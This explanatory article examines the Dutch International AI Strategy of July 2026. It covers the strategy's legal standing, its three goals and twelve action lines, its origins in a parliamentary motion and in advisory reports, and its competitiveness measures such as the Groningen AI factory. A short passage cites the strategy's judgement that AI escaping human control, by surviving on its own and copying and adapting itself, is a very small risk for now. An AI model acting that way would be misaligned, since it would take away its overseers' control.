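# The Dutch International AI Strategy of July 2026

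## What is the Dutch international AI strategy?

The Netherlands' International AI Strategy is a 12-page government policy document on how the country will work with other countries on artificial intelligence (AI). Its original Dutch title is *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, and its subtitle translates as "AI for values, prosperity and resilience". It covers the government's dealings abroad on AI, from trade missions to talks on autonomous weapons.

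The Dutch cabinet sent the strategy to parliament on 3 July 2026. The signatories were Tom Berendsen, minister of foreign affairs, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, minister for foreign trade and development cooperation, and Willemijn Aerdts, state secretary for digital economy and sovereignty. As a state secretary, Aerdts ranks below a minister and handles part of the work of the Ministry of Economic Affairs.

Both chambers of the Dutch parliament received the strategy on the same day. Voters directly elect the House (Tweede Kamer), which is the main check on the cabinet. The Senate (Eerste Kamer) mostly considers bills that the House has already approved. According to the House of Representatives' *Duties and rights*, the Senate makes only limited use of its right to scrutinise the government. In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026) told the Senate that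 the strategy carries out a motion from 2024.

### Legal and political standing

The council of ministers (Ministerraad), the cabinet's formal meeting, adopted the strategy on 3 July 2026, the day it was published. The council's list of decisions, *Besluitenlijst van de vergadering gehouden op 3 juli 2026* (2026), includes the item under the business of a sub-council for defence and for international, national and economic security. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs produced the text in close cooperation with the ministries of Defence; Economic Affairs; the Interior; Justice and Security; and Education, Culture and Science.

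Unlike a law, the strategy does not require any company or citizen to do anything. It sets out what the cabinet intends, and ministers and diplomats can act on it within their existing powers and budgets. Anything beyond that takes a new law or a new budget, and the strategy includes no spending figures. Ministers also adopted a defence industry bill, on the same list, that would let the government impose obligations on a small number of companies in extreme cases. That bill had to go to the Council of State, which advises on legislation, and cannot become law until both chambers have passed it, whereas the AI strategy needed only a covering letter.

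Ministers may not spend money or take on obligations before parliament has agreed, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's explanatory note *Fiche Budgetrecht* (2025). The House can amend a budget bill, while the Senate can only accept or reject it whole. If parliament has not approved a budget by the start of the year, ministers continue existing policy with restraint and, with narrow exceptions, do not start new policy.

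This matters more than usual because the cabinet of Prime Minister Rob Jetten, in office since 23 February 2026, has no majority. Its three parties, the centrist D66, the right-wing liberal VVD and the Christian Democrat CDA, hold 66 of the 150 seats in the House and need opposition votes in both chambers to pass legislation (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Jetten cabinet survives crisis as coalition agrees to carry on*). The coalition nearly collapsed in November 2026, when the VVD voted against its own cabinet's 2027 tax plan after D66 and the CDA had made a deal on it with two opposition parties. The plan passed the House with 76 votes, the smallest possible majority.

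Four days of crisis talks kept the coalition together. The three parties then brought in Sybrand Buma, vice-president of the Council of State, for a month to help them reach agreements with the opposition. Darroch (2026) described his exact role as unclear in *Opposition sceptical of Jetten's plans for cabinet reboot*. The Senate still has to approve the tax plan, and its vote is planned for the last week before Christmas. The cabinet can carry out the strategy's diplomacy on its own authority, but a plan that costs new money would depend on parties outside the coalition.

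### Basic concepts

The **AI value chain** is everything AI depends on. The Dutch government describes it as running from raw materials and chips, through cloud computing and data, to models and applications. The government argues that whoever controls the chain has great influence over the economy, security, values and knowledge. The Netherlands is strong near the beginning of the chain, where companies such as ASML build the machines that make advanced chips. It is weak further along, where European companies, governments and research institutions rely largely on technology from suppliers outside Europe.

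A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Dutch text uses the phrase "the most advanced AI models", and the cabinet considers secure access to them part of sovereignty.

**Compute** is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It depends on chips, data centres and electricity, so a country can be short of it. In the Netherlands, the AI factory in Groningen will combine a centre of expertise with a supercomputer built for AI. According to a government letter in the papers of the Tweede Kamer, it is intended for innovative smaller firms, startups, researchers and public bodies. The most advanced AI is hard to develop without large amounts of compute, so some governments and researchers think AI could be supervised by tracking or controlling access to such amounts, an approach called **compute governance**.

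**AI sovereignty** is the strategy's term for having enough capability and choice of suppliers to avoid being at the mercy of another country or company. The cabinet calls full independence in the value chain neither achievable nor desirable. It wants to phase out the dependencies it considers risky, spread its trade over more partners, and invest where the Netherlands is or could become indispensable. The idea is close to "open strategic autonomy", which an earlier Dutch government letter described as the EU's ability to protect public interests based on its own insights and choices while working with international partners. Neither text has a measure for when a dependency becomes risky, which leaves the cabinet considerable room in applying the term.

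Some of those partners are **middle powers**, countries with influence and technical strength but far less than the United States or China.

The **EU AI Act** is the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI. It sets stricter requirements for AI systems that could do more harm. The Dutch cabinet wants to help develop the act further and put it into practice in Europe, and to promote it as a reference point elsewhere.

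### Questions, goals and action lines

Most of the first seven pages consist of a summary and an analysis of the international situation. The analysis leads to three guiding questions:

1. How can the Netherlands and Europe position themselves on international markets so that AI strengthens their prosperity and competitiveness?
2. How can they increase their strategic autonomy and resilience in the AI value chain, to protect security and the economy?
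3. How can they ensure that AI develops in line with their values and human rights, and that the risks to security and society stay manageable?

Each question has a matching goal. In the official English wording on the Dutch government's page for the strategy, the goals are "to boost our competitiveness, strengthen our AI sovereignty", and ensure "the responsible and safe use of AI". The cabinet presents the goals as supporting one another: competitiveness keeps the country economically and strategically relevant, sovereignty protects its interests, and responsible use safeguards its values.

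The strategy's goals can conflict. The cabinet wants to help Dutch AI companies export, including in defence, but also to control exports of AI with both civilian and military uses. It promises to weigh economic, security and rule-of-law interests together when choosing partner countries, but does not say which takes priority when they conflict.

The strategy groups twelve numbered action lines under its goals. Under each action line, the cabinet lists what the Netherlands will do. The first digit of an action line's number shows which goal it belongs to.

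| Action line | Subject | What the Netherlands plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Joint investment | Press in the EU for large shared projects in AI infrastructure, chip design and chip production |
| 1.2 | Market access | Use embassies, trade missions and trade instruments to help Dutch AI suppliers sell abroad and find investors |
| 1.3 | Innovation partnerships | Develop AI with partner countries and share test sites, talent and knowledge |
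| 1.4 | Sustainable AI | Promote energy-efficient AI and green data centres with European and other partners |
| 2.1 | Dependencies | Reduce risky dependencies with EU partners, encourage open and European language models, and secure access to AI that Europe lacks |
| 2.2 | Strategic partnerships | Build ties with countries in key positions in the value chain, stay connected to the AI leaders, and cooperate with like-minded middle powers |
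| 2.3 | Europe's external role | Make AI a regular part of EU foreign, security and defence policy, and use the Dutch EU presidency in 2029 to anchor it there |
| 2.4 | Protecting capabilities | Control sensitive exports, screen foreign investments, prevent leaks of knowledge, and explore compute governance |
| 3.1 | International norms | Promote the EU AI Act and related international agreements abroad, and work for responsible military use of AI |
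| 3.2 | Technical standards | Support standards for safe, transparent and accountable AI, and look for a larger Dutch role in shaping them |
| 3.3 | Rights and resilience | Put risks such as discrimination and disinformation on the agenda, seek to join an international network on testing advanced AI, and study whether to found a Dutch AI safety institute |
| 3.4 | AI-driven threats | Work with other countries to detect, prevent and limit cyberattacks, disinformation and risky military uses |

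The grouping is not always consistent. When describing its goals, the cabinet puts resilience against AI-driven threats under sovereignty, but action line 3.4, which covers these threats, is under responsible and safe use.

The twelve lines take up little more than four pages, and most of them commit the government to an effort without specifying a result. Lines 1.1, 2.1 and 2.3 open with what the Netherlands will argue for within the EU, so their outcome also depends on the European Commission and the other member states. The cabinet promises only to explore (*verkennen*) three of the more specific ideas and remains free to drop them. These are compute governance, a more active role in standardisation, and an AI safety institute, which would be a public body that tests advanced models and advises the government on their risks.

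The strategy also sets few firm dates. Most are tied to posts the Netherlands holds or will hold anyway, such as its chairmanship of the Council of Europe in 2027 and its EU presidency in 2029. In a Digital Government news item of 7 July, *Government launches international strategy for responsible AI* (2026), the government called the strategy a framework and said it would carry out the action lines with its partners "over the coming period".

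### What lies outside its scope

Domestic measures contribute to the same aims but fall outside the strategy, according to a footnote to its summary. Dutch domestic AI policy is older and broader than the strategy. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* traces it back to a Strategic Action Plan for AI in 2019, which the government updated through three wider digital plans between 2021 and 2023. AI is now one of six priorities in the Netherlands' Digitalisation Strategy, according to Digital Government.

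The coalition parties, D66, VVD and CDA, added their own plans in *Aan de slag*, their agreement of 30 January 2026. They promised a national plan for AI compute and support for an AI factory in the north of the country. They also promised to remove land use, energy supply and permit obstacles to building AI infrastructure.

The meeting of 3 July illustrates the division. Besides the AI strategy, the Ministerraad adopted a revised policy on the government's own use of cloud services. Officials had found that the state had come to depend on a small number of suppliers and that risk analyses were often missing. Under the new policy, government bodies should preferably keep email and document management out of the public cloud, and must plan in advance how they would leave a supplier. The second goal of the AI strategy reflects the same concern about dependence, but the cloud policy is a separate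 document because its measures are domestic.

The division between international and domestic policy is not strict. Action line 1.4 builds on a national programme for sustainable digitalisation, and an AI safety institute would be a Dutch body, even if much of its work were international. The cabinet also writes that a strong national and European position makes Dutch international action more effective, so results abroad will depend partly on measures at home. An assessment of the strategy alone would therefore miss much of what the Netherlands spends and builds.

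### How the press release differs

The Dutch government's English press release announces three "lines of action": targeted diplomacy, new coalitions and partnerships, and stronger European AI capacity and infrastructure. These are easy to mistake for the strategy's three goals. The first two are means that the cabinet uses for all three goals. Partnerships, for instance, appear in action lines 1.3, 2.2 and 3.1. The third covers parts of the goals on competitiveness and sovereignty. The release omits several of the harder measures, including export controls, investment screening and the possible safety institute. The word "sovereignty" appears only in Aerdts's title, which the release gives as minister.

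The phrase "safe, fair and responsible AI transition" also comes from the English release. The strategy refers to responsible and safe use. The Dutch release opens instead with the cabinet's wish to protect Dutch interests and values as world relations change fundamentally. The trade publication Security Management reprinted the Dutch release as *Kabinet presenteert internationale AI-strategie*.

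Further down, the Dutch and English versions give different purposes for the same three lines. In the Dutch version, new partnerships should strengthen the country's own industry, while in the English version they should strengthen innovation. European AI capacity is meant to help European industry in the Dutch version and "industry on both sides" in the English one. The most likely explanation is that foreign governments and companies the Netherlands hopes to win as partners will read the English text.

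## Why did the government write it?

The Dutch House of Representatives asked for the strategy on 14 May 2024, when it adopted a motion by MP Jesse Six Dijkstra. A motion does not legally bind the cabinet, but the House expects an answer. The government took a little over two years to respond, and at least three foreign ministers served in that time. Meanwhile, the cabinet received a threat analysis from its security services, advice from its council on foreign policy, and a study of how other countries handle AI diplomacy.

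### The Six Dijkstra motion

The first version, Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski's *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s.* (2024), dates from a debate on digitalisation three weeks earlier. The amended version has the same text and one more signatory, the MP Barbara Kathmann. According to the Tweede Kamer's voting record, *Stemmingen moties Digitalisering* (2024), every party in the House except the far-right FVD voted for it.

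Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s.*, made two requests of the government:

1. Map how AI developments could threaten society, democracy and the rule of law, and which measures to increase resilience would fit in the Netherlands.
2. Produce an international AI strategy, in addition to the existing international cyber strategy, for the diplomacy needed "to counter the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems worldwide".

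The MPs noted that most advanced AI development takes place outside Europe and that it could disrupt society through automated cyber-sabotage, mass surveillance or large-scale disinformation. They also saw a risk of people losing control of advanced autonomous systems.

The second request is much narrower than the strategy it led to. The MPs did not mention exports, investment or dependence on foreign suppliers, which take up most of the strategy's first two goals. But they went further than the strategy in asking the Netherlands to oppose "disruptive autonomous systems", including their development. That phrase does not appear in the strategy, which applies the word "autonomous" only to weapons. The closest it comes is a plan to explore compute governance and a promise to work for international agreements on developing and using AI safely.

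Foreign minister Caspar Veldkamp wrote to the House about the subject on 14 November 2024, and MPs scheduled a round table on an AI diplomacy strategy. The agenda, *Rondetafelgesprek AI diplomatie strategie*, lists the Dutch ambassador-at-large for cyber and security, Ernst Noorman, and several academics who advise governments on AI.

### The 2024 threat analysis

The cabinet answered the first request in December 2024 with a paper by the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD), its military counterpart (MIVD) and the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV). The main conclusion of *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024) is that AI will probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. AI lets people do things with less knowledge, time or money than before, so hackers, spies and extremists who were already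 dangerous can do more damage.

To reach this conclusion, the authors went through the six interests the government uses to assess national security risks: territorial, physical, economic and ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. For each interest, they described how states, criminals or extremists were misusing or could misuse AI. They did not score the damage, for instance in deaths or costs, as a full risk assessment would, and they state in an annex that they did not determine how great a threat AI is. Their analysis therefore gives ministers little basis for deciding which threat deserves the most money.

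Some of the threats were already visible. States were building AI into weapons and military planning, where it can cut decision time from days to minutes or even seconds. If China in particular became better at this than the West, the military balance could shift. Hackers were using language models to write phishing emails and malware, although the intelligence services could not yet see a clear effect on cyberattacks. In July 2024 the AIVD, the MIVD and the Dutch police had helped disrupt a Russian influence campaign that used AI to create fake profiles on the social network X. AI had probably also increased the volume and reach of extremist propaganda, but it was doubtful that this made more people radicalise.

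The passage on economic security is the closest to the later strategy. Europe relied largely on big technology companies for the newest AI, many of them American or Chinese. The authors warned that these companies, or the states behind them, might one day be able to harm the Dutch economy if the government did not give them what they wanted. They saw no substantial threat to physical safety yet. Researchers at the American institute RAND had tested whether language models could be used to make biological weapons and concluded that the models of the time could not.

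The Dutch International AI Strategy says that AI capable of taking control over people is "for the time being" (*vooralsnog*) no threat to national security, and that the chance of it ever becoming one is "very small". It says this because no existing system can survive on its own, copy itself and adapt, and because the danger in the coming years will mostly come from people who misuse AI on purpose. It does not rule out the threat, and mentions recent research in which advanced models carried out relevant tasks. This is more cautious than the strategy's introduction, which says AI will "certainly not" mean the end of humanity. By September 2026 a senator had asked ministers whether the judgment still held (Nicolaï, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*).

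The MPs had also asked which resilience measures would fit in the Netherlands, but the analysis contains no list of them. Van Weel (2024) sent the analysis to the House with *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, in which he promised only to consider its findings in any change to the kingdom's security strategy. Berendsen and colleagues told the Senate in July 2026 that the analysis had met the motion's first request, but judging by the motion's wording, it met only half of that request.

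The AI strategy does not cite the analysis. It refers to the International AI Safety Report of 2026 for the risks of AI, and lists both deliberate misuse and systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably.

### The Advisory Council's recommendations

The Advisory Council on International Affairs (Adviesraad Internationale Vraagstukken, AIV) advises the government and parliament on foreign policy. In a 30-page letter of 17 June 2025, AIV (2025) called for a strong international AI strategy and referred to the Six Dijkstra motion. The council was more concerned about the companies that make AI than about its hostile users, on whom the security services had concentrated. It argued that Dutch society had come to depend on a handful of mostly American technology companies, which would ultimately put private interests above public ones. The new administration in Washington made this concern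 more urgent. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

The council rejected the idea that Europe must choose between regulation and innovation. It attributed this idea to the technology companies themselves, and pointed out that environmental and health rules had led to cleaner cars and safer medicines. It did accept that overlapping rules and uncertainty about enforcement cause problems in Europe. Following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, however, it mainly blamed other factors:

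- a fragmented digital market
- underdeveloped capital markets
- bankruptcy laws and a business culture that discourage risk
- the lack of an active policy for attracting foreign talent

From 2018 to the third quarter of 2023, AI companies in the EU attracted almost €32.5 billion in investment, while those in the United States attracted more than €120 billion.

One of the council's examples is weak. It cited China as a country that regulates AI strictly and still innovates a great deal. Six months earlier, the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV had reported that strict censorship was hampering research in China and had led Chinese companies to invest less in generative AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek's success in early 2025 supports the council's view that strict rules do not prevent innovation, but it does not show that they encourage it.

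The caretaker cabinet that preceded Jetten's replied on 12 December 2025, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025). It fully endorsed the council's analysis and confirmed that it was working on an international AI strategy. Its answers to the five recommendations mostly describe existing policy, and it left the decision on how ambitious to be for the strategy.

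1. **Keep the EU's existing digital rules and make them work.** Besides the AI Act, the council meant the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers dominant digital companies. The rules should stop Big Tech from gaining more power, while the government also supports smaller European firms. The cabinet agreed, and pointed to the AI factory in Groningen and to help for small firms that have to comply with the AI Act. It also wanted simpler European rules, as long as they still achieved their aims. It did not discuss the other two acts.

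2. **Lead a group of European countries in building alternative AI capacity.** The council wanted closer cooperation with France and Germany in particular. The cabinet saw opportunities for a leading role with those two countries and Italy, with which it had just set up a consortium for shared digital infrastructure. It was also exploring cooperation with countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Japan, and called cooperation with the United States essential. Ministries were mapping risky dependencies, but would publish little about them because the results were sensitive.

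3. **Formulate one clear Dutch vision.** Domestic and foreign policy should reinforce each other and promote AI that protects democracy and the rule of law. The cabinet answered that its existing policy documents already showed a coherent vision, which the new strategy would extend abroad.

4. **Take a leading role in a number of existing international initiatives.** The council named the Council of Europe, the OECD and the United Nations as well as the EU, and wanted the Netherlands to help eliminate the most harmful forms of AI. The cabinet listed what it was already doing in these organisations, and wrote that the strategy would be an opportunity to choose where to lead in future.

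5. **Deepen cooperation with like-minded partners in the Global South.** The council was worried about a new digital colonialism, in which poorer countries adopt AI shaped by the languages and political systems of the United States or China. The cabinet listed several projects, but conceded that more work was needed to make the cooperation structural and more ambitious.

The council also wanted a single Dutch point of contact for international cooperation on AI, because responsibility was spread across several ministries. In its reply, the cabinet mentioned working groups between ministries and a planned centre of AI expertise, but no point of contact.

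### What other countries do

In April 2026, three months before the strategy appeared, the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank on international relations, published a study it had carried out for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) looked at four countries with strong AI policies or a lead in a particular field.

| Country | What it does | Weakness, according to Clingendael |
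|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Courts American investors, regulates AI lightly, and runs an AI Security Institute that studies the risks of advanced AI and offers a platform for testing models | Risks to data privacy and sovereignty; withdrawal from international consensus-building |
| Denmark | Promotes AI in public services, aiming to save at least 50 million working hours a year by 2035, and develops open Danish-language models | Limited international presence and little strategy for the private sector |
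| France | Has earmarked almost €2.5 billion for its AI strategy, hosts large summits, and is home to Mistral, Europe's leading developer of language models | No central body for AI; responsibilities spread over existing institutions |
| Singapore | Concentrates on manufacturing, finance, transport and logistics, and biomedical sciences, and provides open-source tools for testing AI | Strong reliance on private initiatives with government support |

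Denmark also shows that a diplomatic lead can be temporary. It was the first country to appoint an ambassador to Silicon Valley, but it later reduced its presence there to make room for an EU operation, as relations with the technology companies came to focus on regulation and risk.

Heijmans and colleagues considered Singapore the most useful model because it is also a small country with limited resources and an interest in safe AI, but they advised the Netherlands to start from its own interests and strengths rather than copy any of the four countries. Most of the policies were too new to evaluate. All four countries also invest relatively heavily in AI, and a country that is already behind on large models may do better to fund theoretical research and specialised applications. Heijmans and colleagues feared that general AI investments would cost large sums of public money that the Netherlands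 might never earn back, especially if there was an AI bubble.

Some of the strengths they had in mind are commercial, in fields where leading Dutch firms own valuable data. Others are diplomatic: the international courts in The Hague, the Dutch record on military AI, and Clingendael's academy for diplomats. Clingendael would benefit if the government followed the suggestion about its academy. They also wanted Dutch research to focus on preventing risks in language models and in AI with both civilian and military uses.

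The study is exploratory, and its scores for the four countries are judgements based on desk research and conversations with experts. Its case for specialising rests more on the small size of the Netherlands than on evidence that specialising has worked elsewhere. The economic part of the strategy takes the same approach and concentrates on sectors where the Netherlands already stands out. The strategy does not mention the study, so it is unclear whether the ministry took the idea from it. The strategy also sets no comparable priority for research into AI risks.

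### How much of the council's advice survived

The strategy refers to both the AIV's advice and the cabinet's reply. It adopts part of every recommendation, but usually in a weaker form. The quotations below are translated from the Dutch text.

| AIV recommendation | Decisive words in the strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep EU rules, curb Big Tech, support European firms | "further development and effective implementation of the AI Act" | Adopted for the AI Act and for industry, weakened on Big Tech; the other two acts are omitted |
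| 2. Lead a European group that builds AI capacity | "works within the EU for joint projects" | Weakened: the capacity remains, the leading role does not |
| 3. Formulate one Dutch vision centred on democracy and the rule of law | "one coherent narrative" | Weakened: democracy and the rule of law are one aim among several; the single point of contact is omitted |
| 4. Lead in existing international initiatives and eliminate the most harmful AI | "a limited number of strategic coalitions" | Largely adopted on international forums, weakened on harmful AI |
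| 5. Deepen cooperation with the Global South | "also with countries from the Global South" | Weakened to a general intention |

The council had asked the government to hold on to the AI Act, whereas the cabinet wants to develop it further. The strategy does not specify whether that means stricter or looser rules. The cabinet agrees with the council about the problem with Big Tech, and cites its advice when warning that concentrated power raises questions about democratic control. But its response is mostly to talk to the companies, through its own diplomats and joint EU communication. It also wants to use Europe's market power and regulation strategically, but does not set a goal of preventing these companies from becoming more powerful.

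The cabinet mainly changed the verbs in the second recommendation. The council wanted the Netherlands to lead in building European capacity, while the cabinet promises to "work for" and "aim for" it with others. The cabinet does take the initiative on the EU's external AI policy and on research into military AI. The strategy does not mention France or Germany, although the December letter mentioned innovation pacts with both. It names no country as a future partner, perhaps to keep the government's options open.

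The strategy's single narrative comes close to the clear vision in the council's third recommendation. But the council wanted that vision to promote AI that protects democracy and the rule of law, and the strategy makes this part of its third goal, after competitiveness and sovereignty. The strategy also omits the council's argument that regulation can encourage innovation. The cabinet calls central coordination a condition for success but doesn't name a coordinator or a point of contact.

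On the fourth recommendation, the December letter had suggested that the strategy would choose where the Netherlands should lead. The July text gives criteria for that choice, such as a good chance of spreading European norms and little overlap with other initiatives. But it lists the Council of Europe, the UN, the OECD and several other forums without ranking them, so most of the choice still has to be made. The council wanted to eliminate the most harmful forms of AI, whereas the strategy aims to counter AI-driven repression by autocratic regimes and to promote responsible military use. It similarly weakens the Six Dijkstra motion's call to oppose disruptive autonomous systems.

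The strategy leaves out more of the fifth recommendation than of any other. The cabinet still wants countries with little AI capacity to benefit from the technology and keep their digital sovereignty. But the strategy mentions the Global South by name only once, in a list of partners for talks about risks. It also omits the Tweede Kamer letter's suggestion to work through Global Gateway, the EU's programme for investment in infrastructure abroad. This was also the area where the previous cabinet had admitted that existing efforts fell short.

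The strategy also aims to secure access to the most advanced AI models, a priority that appears in neither the motion nor the council's five recommendations. In their covering letter, Berendsen and colleagues wrote that recent developments around such models showed how quickly AI was growing in importance. They gave no examples, but three weeks earlier the US government had forced the American company Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models.

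## How is it meant to make Dutch and European AI more competitive?

The cabinet wants to apply AI in industries where the Netherlands is already strong, and to sell the results abroad. It is counting on joint European projects for the most expensive parts, such as large computing facilities and chip production. The four action lines under this goal include no targets for exports, investment or computing power, so it will be hard to tell whether they have worked.

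### The starting position

In its strategy, the Dutch government calls the country's AI sector "relatively small" but gives no figure. Investment is a rough guide to its size. The consultants' report *Meerwaarde van een AI-gigafabriek in Nederland* (van Benthem, van Ossenbruggen et al., 2025) puts worldwide investment in AI in 2024 at about $150 billion, of which $110 billion went to the United States and about $1 billion to the Netherlands. The United States attracted about six times as much per inhabitant as the Netherlands.

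Europe also has little computing power of its own. The EU has 5% of the world's advanced capacity and the United States has 74%, according to figures that the Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2025) took from the Wennink report, former ASML chief executive Peter Wennink's advice on Dutch prosperity. In the Netherlands, van Benthem and colleagues counted about 22,800 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, at universities and cloud providers. Almost two thirds belonged to American companies such as Microsoft and Google. The count relies partly on estimates because many providers do not publish their numbers. The cabinet considers China ahead of Europe too, in capital, data, energy, computing power and talent, but gives no figures.

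The cabinet sees the use of AI in companies, factories and public services as Europe's best route to a strong international position. It therefore concentrates on sectors where the Netherlands already stands out: high-tech agriculture and food, maritime logistics, chip and machine building, life sciences and health, and the defence industry. Action line 1.2 adds water technology. The cabinet does not estimate how much AI could add to each sector.

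Four months later it chose a different set of sectors for its domestic AI policy: healthcare, energy, food production, security and high tech, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026). Judging by the two lists, port and water companies are a priority for export support but not for domestic AI policy.

### Joint European investment

Under action line 1.1, the Netherlands argues in the EU for large shared projects with an investment agenda, in line with two plans the European Commission published in 2025.

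The **AI Continent Action Plan**, the broader of the two, covers computing infrastructure, access to good data, the use of AI in strategic sectors, skills, and help complying with the AI Act. For infrastructure, the Commission wants publicly funded AI factories, such as the one in Groningen, and much larger, mostly private gigafactories.

The **Apply AI Strategy** is part of the action plan and aims to get more companies and public bodies to use AI. The Commission is putting about €1 billion from existing EU programmes into it until 2027. It covers eleven sectors, so an even split would give each about €90 million. In *Beantwoording vragen over 'Fiche*, Karremans (2026), the economic affairs minister at the time, told MPs that he doubted whether this was enough to speed up AI adoption substantially and saw a risk of spreading the money too thinly.

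Most of the money goes to groups of companies, researchers and public bodies that apply to the Commission for a particular project. Member states have no formal say in how the Commission divides the budget between the strategy's initiatives. Karremans explained that the cabinet can steer mainly by choosing which projects to co-finance. Dutch influence on this action line therefore depends on Dutch money as well as diplomacy in Brussels.

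The Dutch Interior Ministry proposed EuropAI, a project under the Apply AI Strategy. Through it, Dutch public bodies will work with Denmark, Belgium and Luxembourg on independent AI infrastructure and a marketplace where governments can share and reuse AI applications.

### Exports and partnerships

Action line 1.2 is based on the view that Dutch AI suppliers need foreign customers to grow. Embassies and consulates are to help them find markets and investors. Sector-specific trade missions and multi-year programmes should then help companies and research institutions do business and innovate with foreign partners. These are ordinary tools of Dutch trade policy, now applied to AI as a priority.

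Companies need capital as well as customers to expand, and the experts van Benthem and colleagues interviewed widely named a shortage of growth capital as a barrier. Embassies can introduce companies to investors, but the cabinet expects more from two new funding bodies in the Netherlands.

Under action line 1.3, the Netherlands would develop AI with partner countries inside and outside Europe. The partners would share test sites and knowledge, and make it easier for skilled people to move between their countries. Dutch companies could then test products in conditions they cannot find at home. The cabinet does not specify which test sites would be shared.

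A trade mission to the United Kingdom in November 2025 shows how the two action lines can work together. Digital Holland and the Dutch AI coalition AIC4NL helped organise the mission, called "Future of Compute". It focused on AI, chips that compute with light, and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. The Netherlands has research and industry in these fields, and a small country can work in them without having to compete with the largest AI companies. The mission took place before the strategy, and there is no published evidence that it led to contracts or investments.

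### A reputation for sustainable AI

Action line 1.4 is meant to make the Netherlands known as a leader in sustainable AI. The cabinet wants to encourage energy-efficient AI, responsible use and green data centres through its Action Programme for Sustainable Digitalisation (*Actieprogramma Duurzame Digitalisering*). The idea is that low energy use could become a selling point for Dutch products.

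The main instrument abroad is the Sustainable AI Coalition, which France and two UN agencies launched at the Paris summit of February 2025. Governments, companies and researchers work through it to measure and reduce AI's environmental effects. Membership is voluntary, and the cabinet does not say what the Netherlands will contribute.

The Netherlands' work in the EU is more concrete. According to Karremans, it helped set up NERIADE, a network of European countries and the Commission for cooperation on innovation, sustainable AI and shared data. It has also asked the Commission to consider an indicator for sustainable digital infrastructure when it revises the EU's digital targets. This would let governments compare how sustainable each country's digital infrastructure is.

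### The AI factory in Groningen

The AI factory in Groningen is the clearest example of joint European investment in the Netherlands. Its centre of expertise will help users develop and test AI, and its supercomputer will give them computing power for work on AI that is not yet on the market.

The total cost is €202.6 million. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken listed the contributions as follows:

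| Funder | Contribution (€ million) |
|---|---|
| EuroHPC, the EU partnership that buys supercomputers | 71.7 |
| Groningen and northern Drenthe | 60.0 |
| Ministry of Economic Affairs | 31.0 |
| Ministry of Defence | 30.0 |
| Ministry of Education, Culture and Science | 3.9 |
| Ministries of the Interior, Agriculture and Health | 2.0 each |

The regional money comes from Nij Begun, the programme for the area that suffered from decades of gas extraction. The state pays just over a third of the total. A consortium of five organisations is building the factory. It includes TNO, a research organisation, and SURF, which runs computing facilities for Dutch universities.

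In December 2025 the ministry expected the centre of expertise to start in April 2026 and the supercomputer to open in late 2027 or early 2028. On 1 July 2026 the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) told the House that the centre would start in mid-2026, in the former Niemeyer factory in Groningen. It still expected the supercomputer to be fully available in early 2028. EuroHPC had opened the tender for the machine, a second tender for its housing was under way, and the consortium was looking for two directors. Until the supercomputer is ready, the centre will mainly help Dutch users apply for time at AI factories in other EU countries.

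The supercomputer will probably be weaker than planned. In August, Monterie (2026) reported in *Ai-supercomputer Groningen boet aan rekenkracht in door oplopende kosten* that higher component prices were putting pressure on its €64 million investment budget. At the price van Benthem and colleagues used, about €21,000 per GPU, that budget would buy about 3,000 GPUs if the consortium spent it on nothing else. The cabinet has promised to publish a plan for the factory and an estimate of how much computing power the Netherlands needs in early 2027, well after the tender for the machine began.

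### Why the cabinet did not fund a gigafactory

A gigafactory has at least 100,000 GPUs. The Commission wants companies to pay most of the construction costs and all of the running costs. Governments can help by committing to buy computing time. Countries that wanted a gigafactory had to promise money before the official selection began. Groups from countries that had not done so could not compete, although they could still build a facility without EU support.

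The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) announced on 31 March that the budget had no room for such a promise. It preferred gigafactories that the market pays for in full, and wanted computing capacity to grow in stages with demand. It also pointed to the shortage of space and grid capacity.

The letter drew on a study by the research firm Ecorys, which the ministry had commissioned. In that study, van Benthem and colleagues found that:

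- The average gigafactory among the 76 proposals in Europe would cost €4 billion, and the most expensive €9 billion.
- One facility would use 1.6 to 3.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as 0.6 to 1.3 million Dutch households, and take up 30 to 40 hectares.
- Only developers of large language models needed so many GPUs in one place, and no company in the Netherlands could make use of them.
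- Building it would create work for about 4,000 people, but running it would provide only about 300 jobs.
- A Dutch state contribution of roughly €700 million would probably do more good if the government spent it on AI companies and on helping others use AI.

The last finding is an assumption, because the consultants did not calculate the return on either option. They spoke to only nine people and did not do a full cost-benefit analysis. Their overall verdict was more favourable than the cabinet's decision suggests. They concluded that a Dutch gigafactory would have value if many conditions were met, including Dutch users who needed it, enough electricity and sufficient demand.

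The cabinet departed from the study in expecting Dutch users to buy computing time from gigafactories elsewhere in Europe. Van Benthem and colleagues saw little chance of getting usable capacity abroad, because one customer training a model would occupy a whole facility for months. The Netherlands would need guarantees from the host country, which the cabinet's letter does not mention. Buying capacity abroad is more realistic for running existing models, since many customers can share a facility.

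The consultants' technical argument is weaker. They estimated that 100,000 GPUs perform 10²⁵ calculations a month, so training a leading model, which required at least 10²⁶, would take ten months. A model that needed ten times more would take years, and the hardware would be out of date before training finished.

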